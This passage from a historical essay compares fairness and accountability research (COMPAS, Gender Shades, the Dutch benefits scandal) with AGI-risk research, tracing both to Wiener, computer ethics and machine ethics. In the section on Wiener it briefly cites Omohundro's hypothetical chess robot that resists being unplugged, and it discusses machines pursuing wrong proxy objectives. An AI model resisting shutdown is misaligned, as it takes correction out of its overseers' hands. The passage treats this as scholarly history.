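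These rights are less useful for challenging a score. A prisoner who checks his file and finds every fact correct still doesn't know how a formula weighs those facts, or whether it would have rated another man with the same file differently. Later researchers had to ask for access to the models too.

### From biased software to a rule for fair decisions

Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum introduced the standard classification of software bias in "Bias in Computer Systems" (1996). They called a system biased if it systematically and unfairly discriminates against some people in favour of others, and distinguished three sources of bias.

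- *Preexisting bias* comes from society or from the people who commission a system. In the 1980s St George's, a London medical school, used a program to choose which applicants to interview. Its author had modelled it on the school's past decisions, and it marked down women and people with non-European names, as the selectors had.
- *Technical bias* comes from the limits of the machine or from choices made in designing it. A travel agent's screen had room for only a few flights, so whichever airline the ranking put on the first screen got most of the bookings.
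- *Emergent bias* appears only in use. A program for filling in tax forms might work well for the salaried employees its designers had in mind, and then cost people money once many of them were freelancers.

The classification matters because different types of bias need different remedies. Better code can correct a bad ranking of flights, but a flawless program at St George's would still have copied the selectors' bias. Nobody can find emergent bias by inspecting a system before its release. Friedman and Nissenbaum worked in computer ethics, which Joseph Weizenbaum's criticism of computers in the 1970s had helped to shape. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, algorithmic bias had become an academic subject in its own right by the late 1990s.

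In 2008 three data-mining researchers at the University of Pisa, Dino Pedreschi, Salvatore Ruggieri and Franco Turini, published a method for finding discrimination in records of past decisions. Suppose a bank refuses 10% of loan applicants in a city, but 30% of the Black applicants there. Black applicants are refused at three times the overall rate, and the method flags any such ratio above a limit that a regulator might set. The researchers also showed that deleting race from the data is not enough, because a postcode can reveal it. "Fairness through unawareness" became the usual name for this mistake, and *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (2021) likewise explains that it fails because group membership correlates with income, education and much else.

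The name is a play on the title of a paper by Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, which proposed that people who are similar with respect to a task should get similar treatment. To make this exact, they assume a measure *d*(*x*, *y*) of how different two people *x* and *y* are for the purpose at hand, from 0 for no difference to 1 for the greatest. A decision procedure *M* gives each person a probability of each outcome. It is fair if, for every pair,

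*D*(*M*(*x*), *M*(*y*)) ≤ *d*(*x*, *y*),

where *D* is the distance between the two sets of probabilities. If two loan applicants differ by 0.1 and the first has a 70% chance of approval, the second must have a chance between 60% and 80%. Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition. It explains why the procedure has to use chance at all: with a fixed pass mark, one applicant just above the mark would certainly get the loan and a nearly identical one just below it would certainly not. The lender may then pick whichever procedure serves its own interests best, as long as it obeys the condition.

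A simpler rule, statistical parity, only requires a lender to approve the same proportion of each group. Dwork and colleagues showed that this rule is easy to abuse. A company that wants no Black customers could show its offer to equal shares of Black and white users, but choose the Black users least likely to accept it.

Their own rule depends on choosing the measure *d*, which is difficult. They described justifying it as one of the most challenging parts of their framework, and imagined a regulator imposing it or a civil rights organisation proposing it. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) adds that what counts as similar in one context may not count in another. If one applicant has an SAT score of 1300 and another has 1200 but went to a much worse school, the measure could treat them as 100 points apart or as equally able. *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (2016) places the rule in a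 worldview where the data show roughly what people are like. Someone who believes that groups are equally able, and that unequal schooling distorts the scores, would want a measure that corrects for the distortion, but the inequality above can't settle whether that belief is right.

The paper is good evidence of where this research came from, because its method has a known source. Dwork had helped invent differential privacy, a way of answering questions about a database so that the answers hardly change if one person's record changes. Her new rule generalises differential privacy by replacing nearly identical databases with similar people. The paper also draws on earlier ideas of fairness from John Rawls, economics, game theory and law.

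One of its authors, Moritz Hardt, then organised a workshop with Barocas on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning (FAT/ML), held in Montreal on 12 December 2014 as part of NIPS, the main machine-learning conference. The announcement, NeurIPS's *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, cited a White House review from earlier that year that warned that big data could harm people in ways that went beyond privacy. The data scientist Cathy O'Neil attended and was delighted that the workshop had happened at all. In *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models* (2014), a post on her blog mathbabe, she recalled that nobody else seemed to be paying attention to these questions when she left her job in 2011 to study them.

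### COMPAS and the impossibility result

ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, brought the subject to a much larger audience in May 2016. It investigated COMPAS, a Northpointe product that scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. The score draws on 137 questions, and ProPublica's *Machine Bias* reported that Northpointe would not disclose how it combined the answers. Judges in Broward County, Florida, saw the scores when deciding whom to release before trial.

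Larson, Mattu and colleagues (2016), in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, explained the method. They obtained the scores through a public records request, matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth, and counted anyone whom the police arrested for a new offence within two years as having reoffended. They treated scores of 5 and above, which Northpointe labels medium or high, as a prediction that someone would reoffend. For 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants, this gave:

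| | Black defendants | White defendants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Rated medium or high, among those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| Rated low, among those who reoffended | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those rated medium or high | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica drew attention to the second and third rows. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be rated medium or high risk. They were about three times as likely to be rated high risk (16% against 5%).

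In reply, Northpointe cited the last row of the table. It argued that because a medium or high rating meant roughly the same thing for both races, a judge who relied on it would not be treating anyone unequally. Anthony Flores, Kristin Bechtel and Christopher Lowenkamp also reanalysed the data. They found no evidence of "predictive bias" by race, according to CJI, the criminal-justice institute where Bechtel worked. The term comes from educational testing, and they were essentially applying Cleary's criterion from the 1960s, which had survived in the professional standards for tests, so here the old research did influence the new dispute directly. ProPublica accepted that the predictions were about equally accurate for both groups, but insisted that the errors did different kinds of damage.

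Both sides had their sums right. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why. For any group of defendants, let

- *p* be the base rate, the fraction of the group who reoffend;
- FPR be the false positive rate, the fraction of non-reoffenders whom the score flags as risky;
- FNR be the false negative rate, the fraction of reoffenders whom it fails to flag;
- PPV be the positive predictive value, the fraction of flagged people who reoffend.

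If the group has *N* members, *pN* of them reoffend and the score flags (1 − FNR)*pN* of those. For every reoffender it flags, it also flags (1 − PPV)/PPV people who do not reoffend, which follows from the definition of PPV. The number of people wrongly flagged is therefore (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)*pN*. Dividing by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who do not reoffend gives

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

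Suppose a score has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.35 in two groups. The product of the last two factors is then 0.4/0.6 × 0.65, or about 0.433. In a group with a base rate of 0.5, the first factor is 1, so the false positive rate is about 43%. In a group with a base rate of 0.4, the first factor is 0.4/0.6, so the false positive rate is about 29%. A high-risk rating is equally likely to be correct in both groups, and the score identifies the same share of reoffenders in each, but people who don't reoffend are 1.5 times as likely to be rated high-risk in the first group as in the second.

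One could equalise the false positive rates by raising the second group's rate to 43%. Of 1,000 people in that group, 400 reoffend and the score flags 260 of them. At the higher rate, it would also flag 260 of the 600 who do not reoffend. Half of the flagged people would then reoffend instead of 60%, and a judge who knew this would have a reason to take the rating less seriously for that group than for the other.

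Better software cannot avoid the conflict, which follows from an arithmetic identity. PPV, FPR and FNR can all be equal across groups only if the base rates are equal or the score makes no mistakes, the same exceptions Darlington found in 1971. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, and Sam Corbett-Davies and colleagues, proved closely related results at about the same time as Chouldechova.

The identity does not show whether the base rates are right, however. They are based on arrests, because nobody observed who actually reoffended. If officers patrol Black neighbourhoods more heavily, some of the gap between 51% and 39% reflects policing, and Northpointe's reassuring last row has the same flaw as ProPublica's figures. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*, also found a mistake in the data. ProPublica had applied the two-year cut-off to people who did not reoffend but had failed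 to apply it properly to those who did. This made the reoffending rates too high and affected PPV, but largely did not change the false positive and false negative rates that ProPublica had emphasised.

The harm a wrong risk score does also depends on how the score is used. Chouldechova points out that some agencies use risk scores to decide who gets extra help, so a person wrongly flagged as high risk gets a service he didn't need. The same error does far more harm if a court keeps him in jail because of it. Thorndike had made this point about tests, and it became much harder to ignore after COMPAS, because statistics had turned out not to settle which error a court should care about.

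### From measuring bias to asking who has power

The FAT/ML workshops grew into an independent conference, which first met in New York in February 2018. The best-known paper from that meeting, "Gender Shades" by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested commercial programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that label a face as male or female. Existing collections of test photographs contained mostly light-skinned people, so Buolamwini and Gebru assembled 1,270 pictures of members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries and classified them by skin type.

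All three programs were right about 88% to 94% of the time overall. For darker-skinned women, the error rate was 20.8% for Microsoft, 34.5% for Face++ and 34.7% for IBM. For lighter-skinned men, no program's error rate was above 0.8%. The companies could advertise good accuracy because a failure concentrated in one group doesn't show in an average.

The companies responded quickly. When Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test on newer versions, errors for darker-skinned women had fallen to about 17% for IBM and under 5% for the others. This was an unusually clear success for an academic audit, but it troubled some people in the field because a program that recognises Black women more accurately also helps the police track them better. The satire *A Mulching Proposal* (2019) took this worry to an extreme. It describes an algorithm for turning elderly people into food, then uses standard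 audits to make it fairer, more accountable and more transparent.

Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker had been pressing such questions from within the industry, Crawford at Microsoft Research and Whittaker at Google. Crawford attacked the preoccupation with superintelligence in a 2016 newspaper article. That year the two held a symposium with the Obama White House on the social effects of AI "in the near-term", and the following year they founded the AI Now Institute at New York University. AI Now asked who buys these systems, who profits and who lives with the results. Its 2019 report called for a ban on the use, in important decisions, of software that supposedly reads people's emotions. Making the software more accurate would not meet this demand.

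The conference moved in the same direction. It joined the ACM, the main professional body for computing, in 2019 and has used the name FAccT since 2021. Its *2020 Program* included papers on new fairness measures as well as sessions on practice and critique, one of them called "Burn, Dream and Reboot!".

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" appeared at the 2021 conference. It was written by Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender, Bender's student Angelina McMillan-Major, and Margaret Mitchell, who had co-written the history of test fairness and now led Google's ethical AI team with Gebru. They argued that the race to build ever larger language models harmed people other than the builders. Training used a great deal of energy, and the models were least likely to benefit the people most at risk from climate change. The training text came mostly from the people who write most online. Filters meant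 to remove pornography also removed pages where gay people wrote about their own lives. The collection was too large to document, so nobody knew everything it contained.

The phrase "stochastic parrot" refers to a model that strings words together by probability, without reference to meaning. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" warned that readers would read meaning into the text themselves and trust it. It cited the case of a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested in 2017 after Facebook's translation software turned his "good morning" into "attack them". Many researchers reject the claim that language models have no understanding, and the claim has become harder to defend as the models have improved. The paper's points about energy, documentation and whose writing goes into the training data would hold even if the claim were wrong.

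Before publication, Google's managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or take the employees' names off it. She asked who had objected and why, and said that if Google did not tell her, she would agree on a date to leave. In December 2020 Google told her it accepted her resignation with immediate effect, but she says it fired her. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, said the paper ignored work on making models more efficient and less biased. Thousands of employees and academics signed a protest. In February 2021 Google fired Mitchell too, accusing her of moving confidential files out of the company.

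A year after leaving Google, Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) with $3.7 million from foundations including Ford and MacArthur. She wanted researchers to be able to work with affected communities without a technology company deciding what they published. She and her three co-authors later replied jointly to an open letter calling for a pause in AI development.

### Why these researchers start from present harms

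The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is probably the best illustration of the FAccT case. For years the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, often because of a missing signature or a small error on a form, and demanded that they repay everything they had received. A risk-scoring system helped officials choose whom to investigate, and it treated not having Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. Families lost their homes and some marriages broke up. Parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no answer, because officials could not see why the system had picked those parents. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

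Victims can testify to what happened and auditors can examine the files, so the evidence does not depend on a forecast. The system was not especially intelligent, and making it do what its owners wanted more reliably would not have helped, because the owners wanted to pursue these people. FAccT researchers conclude that the central question about AI is who gets to use it on whom, and what the people it is used on can do about it. They also argue against leaving such problems until later, because institutions that cannot correct a crude scoring system are unlikely to cope well with a sophisticated one.

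Supporters of automated decisions object that the alternative to a biased algorithm is usually a biased human. Hutchinson and Mitchell found the same worry among defenders of testing in the 1970s, who expected interviews to be more prejudiced than exams. Kleinberg and colleagues provide some good evidence for this objection. They estimated from New York City records that using an algorithm could cut crime by defendants awaiting trial by up to 25% without jailing more people, or cut the number jailed by up to 42% without increasing crime, while reducing racial disparities.

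This is a strong argument against simply going back to judges' instincts. But the policy was simulated, and real judges can overrule scores selectively. A vendor's mistake also repeats in every county that buys the product, whereas one judge's prejudice affects one courtroom, where lawyers can see it and appeal. Whether the machine is an improvement therefore has to be settled case by case, which requires the access that Northpointe refused.

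### Did companies capture the field?

Some of the harshest criticism of this research came from the political left. Rodrigo Ochigame, who had worked on AI ethics at the MIT Media Lab, argued in *The Invention of "Ethical AI"* (The Intercept, 2019) that technology companies had promoted the whole subject to avoid legal restrictions. The article attracted more notice because the lab's director, Joichi Ito, who had been a leading figure in academic AI ethics, had just resigned over his financial ties to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein.

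Ochigame distinguished between banning a technology, regulating it lightly and leaving companies to police themselves. San Francisco and three other cities passed strict bans on facial recognition in 2019. Meanwhile, as The Intercept reported, Microsoft lobbied for weaker laws that would require technical steps such as tests for bias. Large companies can afford the staff to run such tests, so they may prefer a mild law to none. Ochigame conceded that some research on AI ethics was useful, but thought most of the well-funded work fitted these companies' agenda.

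Funding is the best evidence for the charge. *Follow the Money*, by DataEthics.eu, singles out a $27 million fund for AI ethics and governance at MIT and Harvard. The fund's first director had run Google's public policy on AI. Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher, was on the European Union's expert group on AI when the term "red lines", for uses that should be off limits, was removed from its guidelines. In Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to ‘delay and avoid’ regulation* (2019), he accused companies of creating an industry of "ethics washing".

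This can't be right as an account of where fairness research came from, because test fairness, disparate impact and the 1973 code are all decades older than the lobbying that Ochigame dates to 2016. Ochigame also acknowledged some earlier papers. Peter Asaro gives a better reply in Public Seminar by distinguishing two things that are both called AI ethics. Companies produced ethics boards and over a hundred sets of principles, which nobody could enforce, while sociologists, lawyers and computer scientists studied discrimination, often embarrassing the companies. Buolamwini used her findings to ask Congress for a moratorium on government use of facial recognition, which a lobbyist for light regulation would not have wanted.

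The separation was never complete, though. *Fairness Through Awareness* had five authors, three of whom worked for Microsoft or IBM, and the other two did part of the work while visiting Microsoft. Dwork and colleagues expressed a "fundamental skepticism regarding the vendor" and wanted outsiders to set the standard for judging which people are similar. They also promised that a guarantee of fairness would free the vendor "from regulatory concerns". Ochigame could cite that promise, though the researchers' defenders could point to their skepticism about the vendor.

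People on both sides also cite Gebru's departure. Google got rid of her and Mitchell, so they had plainly not been captured. But a company that can remove the leaders of its ethics team over a paper can also influence what the remaining members write, and no one outside would see the papers they decided against. The FAccT conference suspended Google's sponsorship in 2021. Foundation money makes researchers less dependent on companies, but some of it comes from people who made their fortunes in technology. Most of the $27 million at MIT and Harvard came from Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, and from the philanthropic firm of eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar, who also funded The Intercept.

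## The case for common origins in cybernetics, computer ethics and machine ethics

Both groups count Norbert Wiener among their founders. Wiener was a mathematician at MIT who worked on anti-aircraft guns during the Second World War. A gun that tracks a plane and corrects its own aim has to act on information about its surroundings, much as an animal does. He developed cybernetics, the science of feedback and control, from that comparison. Historians of computer ethics, the field in which Friedman and Nissenbaum worked, say he started it. AGI-risk researchers quote his warning about machines that pursue the wrong purpose. Wiener's writing is the best evidence for the common-source account because it covers both kinds of danger, sometimes in the same book.

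### What Wiener warned about

In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), Wiener predicted that demand for workers who do purely repetitive factory jobs would end abruptly. A computer would run the factory, with thermometers and gauges as its sensors, and would also take over the simpler decisions of clerks and accountants. The philosopher Terrell Bynum writes in *Norbert Wiener’s Vision* that Wiener feared unscrupulous owners would get rich at the expense of the people they laid off, and that he met union leaders and managers to discuss rules that might prevent it.

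The book also discusses a machine for governing, which Dominique Dubarle, a French friar, had imagined in a review of Wiener's earlier book *Cybernetics*. Wiener doubted that such a machine would take over by itself. He was more afraid that a group of people would use it to control everyone else, which is close to what FAccT researchers say about risk scores and face recognition. But he also compared a learning machine to a genie, and warned that nothing obliges it to make the decisions people would have made.

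In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) defended the warning about the genie against an objection he often heard, that machines could not be dangerous because nothing comes out of a machine that nobody has put in. He answered with the example of an IBM checkers program. It chose its moves using a weighted sum of factors such as the value and mobility of its pieces, and periodically reviewed past games to find weights that would have fitted the wins better. After 10 to 20 hours of learning, it could beat its programmer, who had supplied the factors but could not foresee the strategy.

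A machine like this does harm if people give it the wrong purpose and cannot stop it in time. Wiener imagined a bottle factory whose computer aims for maximum output. Unsaleable bottles pile up and bankrupt the owner before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Output was a proxy objective, a measurable target that stands in for the real goal, here profit.

Wiener's military example was more serious. A machine could not learn to fight a nuclear war from experience, because humanity would be dead before it had enough, so it would have to learn from war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine might choose a strategy that wins on points but destroys the country.

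Wiener thought speed was a large part of the danger. He compared people in charge of a fast machine to patients with ataxia, whose muscles work but who fall over because they cannot sense the position of their bodies. People may likewise be able to switch a machine off but find out too late that they should. If so, he wrote, they need to be sure they have given it "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

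For this argument to apply, a machine only has to be faster than people at its task, not cleverer, so it covers a factory computer in 1960 as well as a superintelligence. Wiener also discussed machines that are cleverer than people. He observed that a slave owner wants a slave who is both intelligent and obedient, but that complete intelligence and complete obedience are incompatible. He thought that as machines improved, the takeover Samuel Butler had foreseen was getting closer.

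Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written the checkers program, replied in *Science* that September. "A machine is not a genie", he wrote, in a passage that Today in Science History reprints. He argued that a machine has no will, and that any apparent intentions are the programmer's or "subsidiary intentions" derived from them by following the programmer's rules. He thought anyone who disagreed either believed in magic or considered the human will an illusion.

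Samuel was right that his program had no will, but Wiener's argument does not depend on machines having one. The bottle factory does exactly what its owner told it to do. The difficulty lies in subsidiary intentions, because a machine can follow the rules correctly and arrive at an intention that its programmer never considered and would have forbidden. Omohundro's chess robot, which resists being unplugged so that it can keep playing chess, has such an intention.

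Samuel had the stronger argument about responsibility. If the purposes in a machine are always somebody's, a lender whose program rejects people unfairly cannot blame the program. Wiener would have agreed, at least in 1952, when he wrote that computers threatened people only as an embodiment of "our own stupidities and shortcomings". In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) thought Wiener had been complacent in 1952 because he underestimated how far computers would come. But Samuel also complained that Wiener had later developed "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation". The complaint seems unfair. In an interview with U.S. News & World Report, *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, Wiener said there was definitely a danger of computers getting the upper hand, but he blamed it mainly on people's "intellectual laziness".

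### Who read Wiener, and when

Those who now claim Wiener as a founder mostly draw on different passages. Bynum, who also wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer and Information Ethics*, relies on Wiener's books, above all the principles of justice in *The Human Use of Human Beings*. One of these principles is that what is just between two people must remain just if they change places. Bynum mentions the war-gaming machines only as one of many threats to human security.

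Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist, prefers Wiener's 1960 article. A 2016 paper he wrote with three colleagues, on machines that learn what people want, opens with Wiener's sentence about the purpose we really desire, and Russell quoted it again in *Human Compatible* (2019). In *Contesting AI Safety*, Wang (2024) places Wiener only on the AGI-risk side. Wang traces the fear of extinction to cybernetics and transhumanism, and argues that the concern with preventing discrimination draws on conventional safety science.

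Wiener can only be the common source if people read him at the time, and most didn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that many contemporaries regarded him as an eccentric when he wrote about ethics, and that he did not see himself as starting a new branch of it. The term "computer ethics" comes from Walter Maner, who had never heard of Wiener's work on the subject. Maner was teaching medical ethics in Virginia in 1976 when he noticed that familiar problems became harder once a computer was involved. He designed a course, wrote a "starter kit" for other teachers and toured the country giving workshops.

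In *A Very Short History of Computer Ethics*, Bynum (2000) admits that the field barely developed from the 1940s to the mid-1960s. Interest returned because of government databases and bank robberies by computer. Donn Parker, who studied computer crime, then led the committee that wrote a code of conduct for the ACM, which now runs the FAccT conference. If others had to found computer ethics again without having read Wiener, he is only its honorary founder.

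Joseph Weizenbaum, also at MIT, had read Norbert Wiener. In the mid-1960s he wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning people's statements into questions. He was shocked that students and staff confided in it, and that some psychiatrists took it as a sign that automated therapy was coming. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that computers should not do certain jobs, such as a therapist's or a judge's, even if they can, because the work requires someone who shares the experience of being human.

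Weizenbaum also described programs that governments and armies depended on but nobody understood any longer, because so many people had patched them over the years. He quoted Wiener's 1960 article on machines that people understand too late, and said that what Wiener had described as a possibility had already happened. FAccT researchers still make both of Weizenbaum's arguments. For example, some worried that more accurate face recognition would help the police track Black women, which is an objection to a use of the software, however well it performs. Weizenbaum's concern that people would hand over their decisions was less useful to AGI-risk researchers, who worried about a machine that would take them.

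*What Is Computer Ethics?*, a prize-winning essay by James Moor (1985), gave the new field its usual definition. Moor argued that computers differ from other tools because people can shape them to do anything that can be described as inputs, outputs and logical steps. Computers therefore keep making new things possible that society has no rules for, which Moor called a "policy vacuum". He thought the job of computer ethics was to fill this vacuum, often after sorting out confused concepts. For instance, before lawmakers can decide how to protect software, they have to decide whether a program is more like a book, an invention or an idea that nobody can own.

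Moor's account of what makes computers hard to trust would suit either group today. Most of what a computer does is invisible, he argued, and this causes three problems:

- People can abuse a computer without anyone noticing, as a programmer did who diverted fractions of a cent from bank interest into his own account.
- Programs contain value judgments that their users cannot see. American Airlines' reservation system, SABRE, sometimes suggested an American flight when a better one was available. A rival airline sued, saying that the bias had contributed to its money troubles.
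- Some calculations are too long for anyone to check. In 1976 a computer spent more than a thousand hours on the proof that four colours are enough for any map. Moor asked how far people should trust such calculations when the military used computers in decisions about launching nuclear weapons.

In 1996, Friedman and Nissenbaum also used airline reservations as an example of bias. Moor's question about nuclear weapons is close to Wiener's, but Moor does not mention Wiener. He was not predicting superhuman machines either. In another article of the period, which Joho the Blog's *Computer Ethics 1985* summarises, he wrote that the results so far did not establish that computers would ever match people at most intellectual tasks.

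### Machine ethics, the nearest thing to a bridge

Computer ethics is mainly about what people should do with computers. Machine ethics tries to build moral reasoning, or at least moral limits, into the computers themselves. It became a field of its own in about 2005, when Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, organised a symposium on it.

The Andersons and a colleague built a program called MedEthEx to advise nurses and doctors on the common dilemma of whether to accept a patient's refusal of a helpful treatment or try again to change the patient's mind. For each option, someone scores how far it satisfies or violates three duties (respecting the patient's autonomy, avoiding harm and doing good) on a scale from −2 to +2. The program derived a rule that fitted cases on which ethicists agreed. Under this rule, staff should challenge a decision that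 is not fully autonomous if accepting it would cause any harm or lose a great deal of benefit.

Colin Allen, a philosopher, and Wendell Wallach, an ethicist at Yale, wrote the best-known book on the subject, *Moral Machines* (2009). They compared "top-down" designs, which turn a moral theory into rules, with "bottom-up" designs, which learn from experience as a child does. They thought a good machine would need both. They believed engineers would need such methods long before anyone built a machine as intelligent as a human, because ordinary software was already making decisions that affected people. They also discussed Yudkowsky's Friendly AI.

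Machine ethics could have been common ground because its central question applies to machines of any ability. One can ask how to make a hospital's computer respect a patient, or how to make a superintelligence do so. Moor, a founder of computer ethics, had joined the field too. In a 2006 article he distinguished machines built to behave well, like a cash machine that gives the right money, from machines that could work out for themselves what is right. He later co-edited *Singularity Hypotheses* (2012), a collection on superhuman AI whose contributors included people from the Singularity Institute.

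One chapter of that book explains why AGI-risk researchers did not think machine ethics was enough. In "The Singularity and Machine Ethics", Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Institute, and his colleague Louie Helm imagine an unstoppable genie that will come back in fifty years, when you must give it a set of moral principles. It will enforce them to the letter throughout the universe.

An AI told to maximise pleasure might convert all available matter, including people, into the smallest circuits that can feel pleasure. If it were told to minimise suffering, the surest way would be to kill everyone painlessly. Adding a rule against each disaster would work only if you thought of them all.

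Muehlhauser and Helm argue that asking people what they value would not help much either, because people do not know. They cite an experiment in which men chose the more attractive of two faces in photographs. The experimenters then secretly swapped the photographs and asked the men to explain their choice. Most did not notice the swap and gave reasons for preferring the face they had turned down. Muehlhauser and Helm think it more promising to work out what people would want if they knew more and had thought about it for longer, though they do not claim to know how.

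A machine ethicist could fairly object that nobody had proposed giving any such theory to a genie. MedEthEx advises a nurse, who can ignore it. Its rule only needs to be good enough for one kind of decision in one kind of setting, and the nurse's judgment makes up for much of what the rule leaves out. Muehlhauser and Helm's argument works only against machines too powerful for anyone to correct. Those are the machines they care about, but their objection hardly matters for most of the machines that Allen, Wallach and the Andersons had in mind.

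FAccT researchers had a different reason to look beyond machine ethics. Building a moral theory into the Dutch tax authority's scoring system would not have improved it much, because the parents needed an official who would listen and a way to appeal.

### From a mortgage to a superintelligence

Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2014) went further than anyone else in combining the two concerns. *The ethics of artificial intelligence* begins with a bank that uses machine learning to approve or reject mortgage applications. A rejected applicant sues for racial discrimination. The bank answers that its algorithm is not given applicants' race, yet the approval rate for Black applicants keeps falling. When the algorithm is tested on ten real applicants whom human judges consider equally qualified, it accepts the white applicants and rejects the Black ones.

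If the algorithm is a complicated neural network, it may be almost impossible to find out why. If the algorithm is more transparent, an auditor might discover that it uses the addresses of people who were born or used to live in poor areas. The chapter concludes that a machine that takes over a job with social consequences must meet the standards that society sets for that job. It should be open to inspection and hard to manipulate, and someone should be responsible when it goes wrong.

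A FAccT researcher could agree with all of this. But Bostrom and Yudkowsky then turn to the safety of more general AI, and use the chess computer Deep Blue to explain why it is a different kind of problem. Deep Blue's programmers could not predict its moves, or they would have been able to play as well as it did, but they could know that it was trying to win. Similarly, engineers could not make a general AI safe by checking what it would do in every situation, and would have to verify what it was trying to achieve. Bostrom and Yudkowsky then discuss the moral status of machines, and end by asking how people could build a mind more ethical than their own.

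The chapter is therefore good evidence that one could hold both concerns, but weak evidence that they had a common origin. Its authors had been writing about superintelligence for about a decade when a draft appeared. They set the mortgage case "in the near future", although in the 1980s St George's had used a program that discriminated against applicants, and in 2008 the researchers in Pisa had published their method for finding discrimination in loan records. Pendleton (2011), a blogger who read the draft, likewise called the case an "intriguing hypothetical situation". People who had learned their ethics from the research on biased software would probably have used a real example.

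### Precursors and parents

Wiener was clearly a precursor of both groups, since he said similar things earlier. It is harder to tell whether both groups also inherited something from this older work, whether through a teacher, an institution or a method.

Bo and colleagues propose that the fields share an ancestry, but their survey of 93 researchers did not ask where the fields came from, so their proposal does not settle the question. They name three older fields, including safety engineering, for which they cite classics such as Charles Perrow's 1984 book on accidents in complex systems. Perrow wrote it after the meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Moor used the same accident as an example of hidden assumptions in software, because the operators had trained on a simulator that never produced two unrelated faults at once.

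But Bo and colleagues also report, citing works from 2022 and 2023, that AI safety expanded to include system safety in response to its critics. If AI safety had grown out of safety engineering, it would hardly have needed to adopt that field's methods so late.

The case for computer ethics as an origin of FAccT research is much stronger. Brey (2009) credits Nissenbaum with the approach of looking for values in a system's design, apart from how anyone uses it, and FAccT researchers routinely work this way. Nissenbaum also supervised the doctorate of Solon Barocas, who later organised the first FAT/ML workshop with Hardt. There is even a weak link back to Wiener through Weizenbaum, whose criticism helped to shape computer ethics.

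Wiener had no comparable influence on AGI-risk research. Good did not cite him in 1965, and Russell quoted him half a century later, after the field had its own institutes. Russell's method for learning what people want came from his earlier work on machine learning, and he uses the quotation from Wiener only to introduce it.

Turing is a more interesting possibility, because Wiener visited England in 1947 and discussed cybernetics with him. But the dates do not fit well. Turing told audiences in 1951 to expect machines to take control, while Wiener still denied in 1952 that machines posed any danger from a will of their own. Both men had read Butler, which is enough to explain why they sound alike.

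Wiener's ideas may have spread without citation, since *The Human Use of Human Beings* sold well and newspapers reported his warnings. The habit most plausibly inherited this way is describing a machine as something that pursues a mathematical objective. AGI-risk researchers ask what happens when the objective is wrong, and Dwork and colleagues let a lender maximise its own objective as long as it obeys a fairness rule. But economists, statisticians and thermostat designers describe their problems in the same way, and very few of them took up either concern.

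## The case for separate origins, and the charge of a eugenic past

If concern about AGI grew out of research on fairness, the research on fairness must have come first. One could get almost any order by setting an early essay from one group against a famous institute from the other, so it is better to compare events of the same kind:

| | AGI risk | Fairness, accountability and transparency |
| --- | --- | --- |
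| An early warning | Turing's talks (1951) | The finding against Motorola's screening test (1964) |
| A definition to work with | Good's ultraintelligent machine (1965) | Cleary's test bias (later 1960s) |
| A statement of the problem for computer scientists | Vinge's Singularity paper (1993) | Friedman and Nissenbaum on biased software (1996) |
| A group or regular event of its own | Singularity Institute (2000) | FAT/ML workshops (2014) |
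| A university institute | Future of Humanity Institute (2005) | AI Now Institute (2017) |
| A wide audience | Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) | ProPublica on COMPAS (2016) |

AGI risk comes first in every row. Even if we count the Singularity Institute only from 2005, by which time it had turned to the dangers of AI, it predates the first FAT/ML workshop by nine years. Concern about AGI risk therefore cannot have come from the FAccT community. The dates would allow it to have come from older work on unfair tests, because Good and Cleary were publishing at about the same time, but nothing in Good's references connects the two.

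The dates would also allow the reverse, that worry about AGI gave rise to fairness research. Nobody seems to believe this, and Gebru's memory of first hearing about the idea counts against it. In Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, the transcript of a public conversation, she recalls meeting someone more than ten years earlier who had just heard Peter Thiel speak at an effective altruism conference. Thiel had apparently said that AI was the most important thing to work on. Her acquaintance defended this with the argument from tiny chances and vast future populations. Gebru thought the argument was ridiculous, and she could ignore it because the people making it were then on the fringe of AI. Although her report of the speech is second-hand, her account shows that one of the best-known FAccT researchers first met the argument as an outsider.

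### Starting from the harm or from the machine

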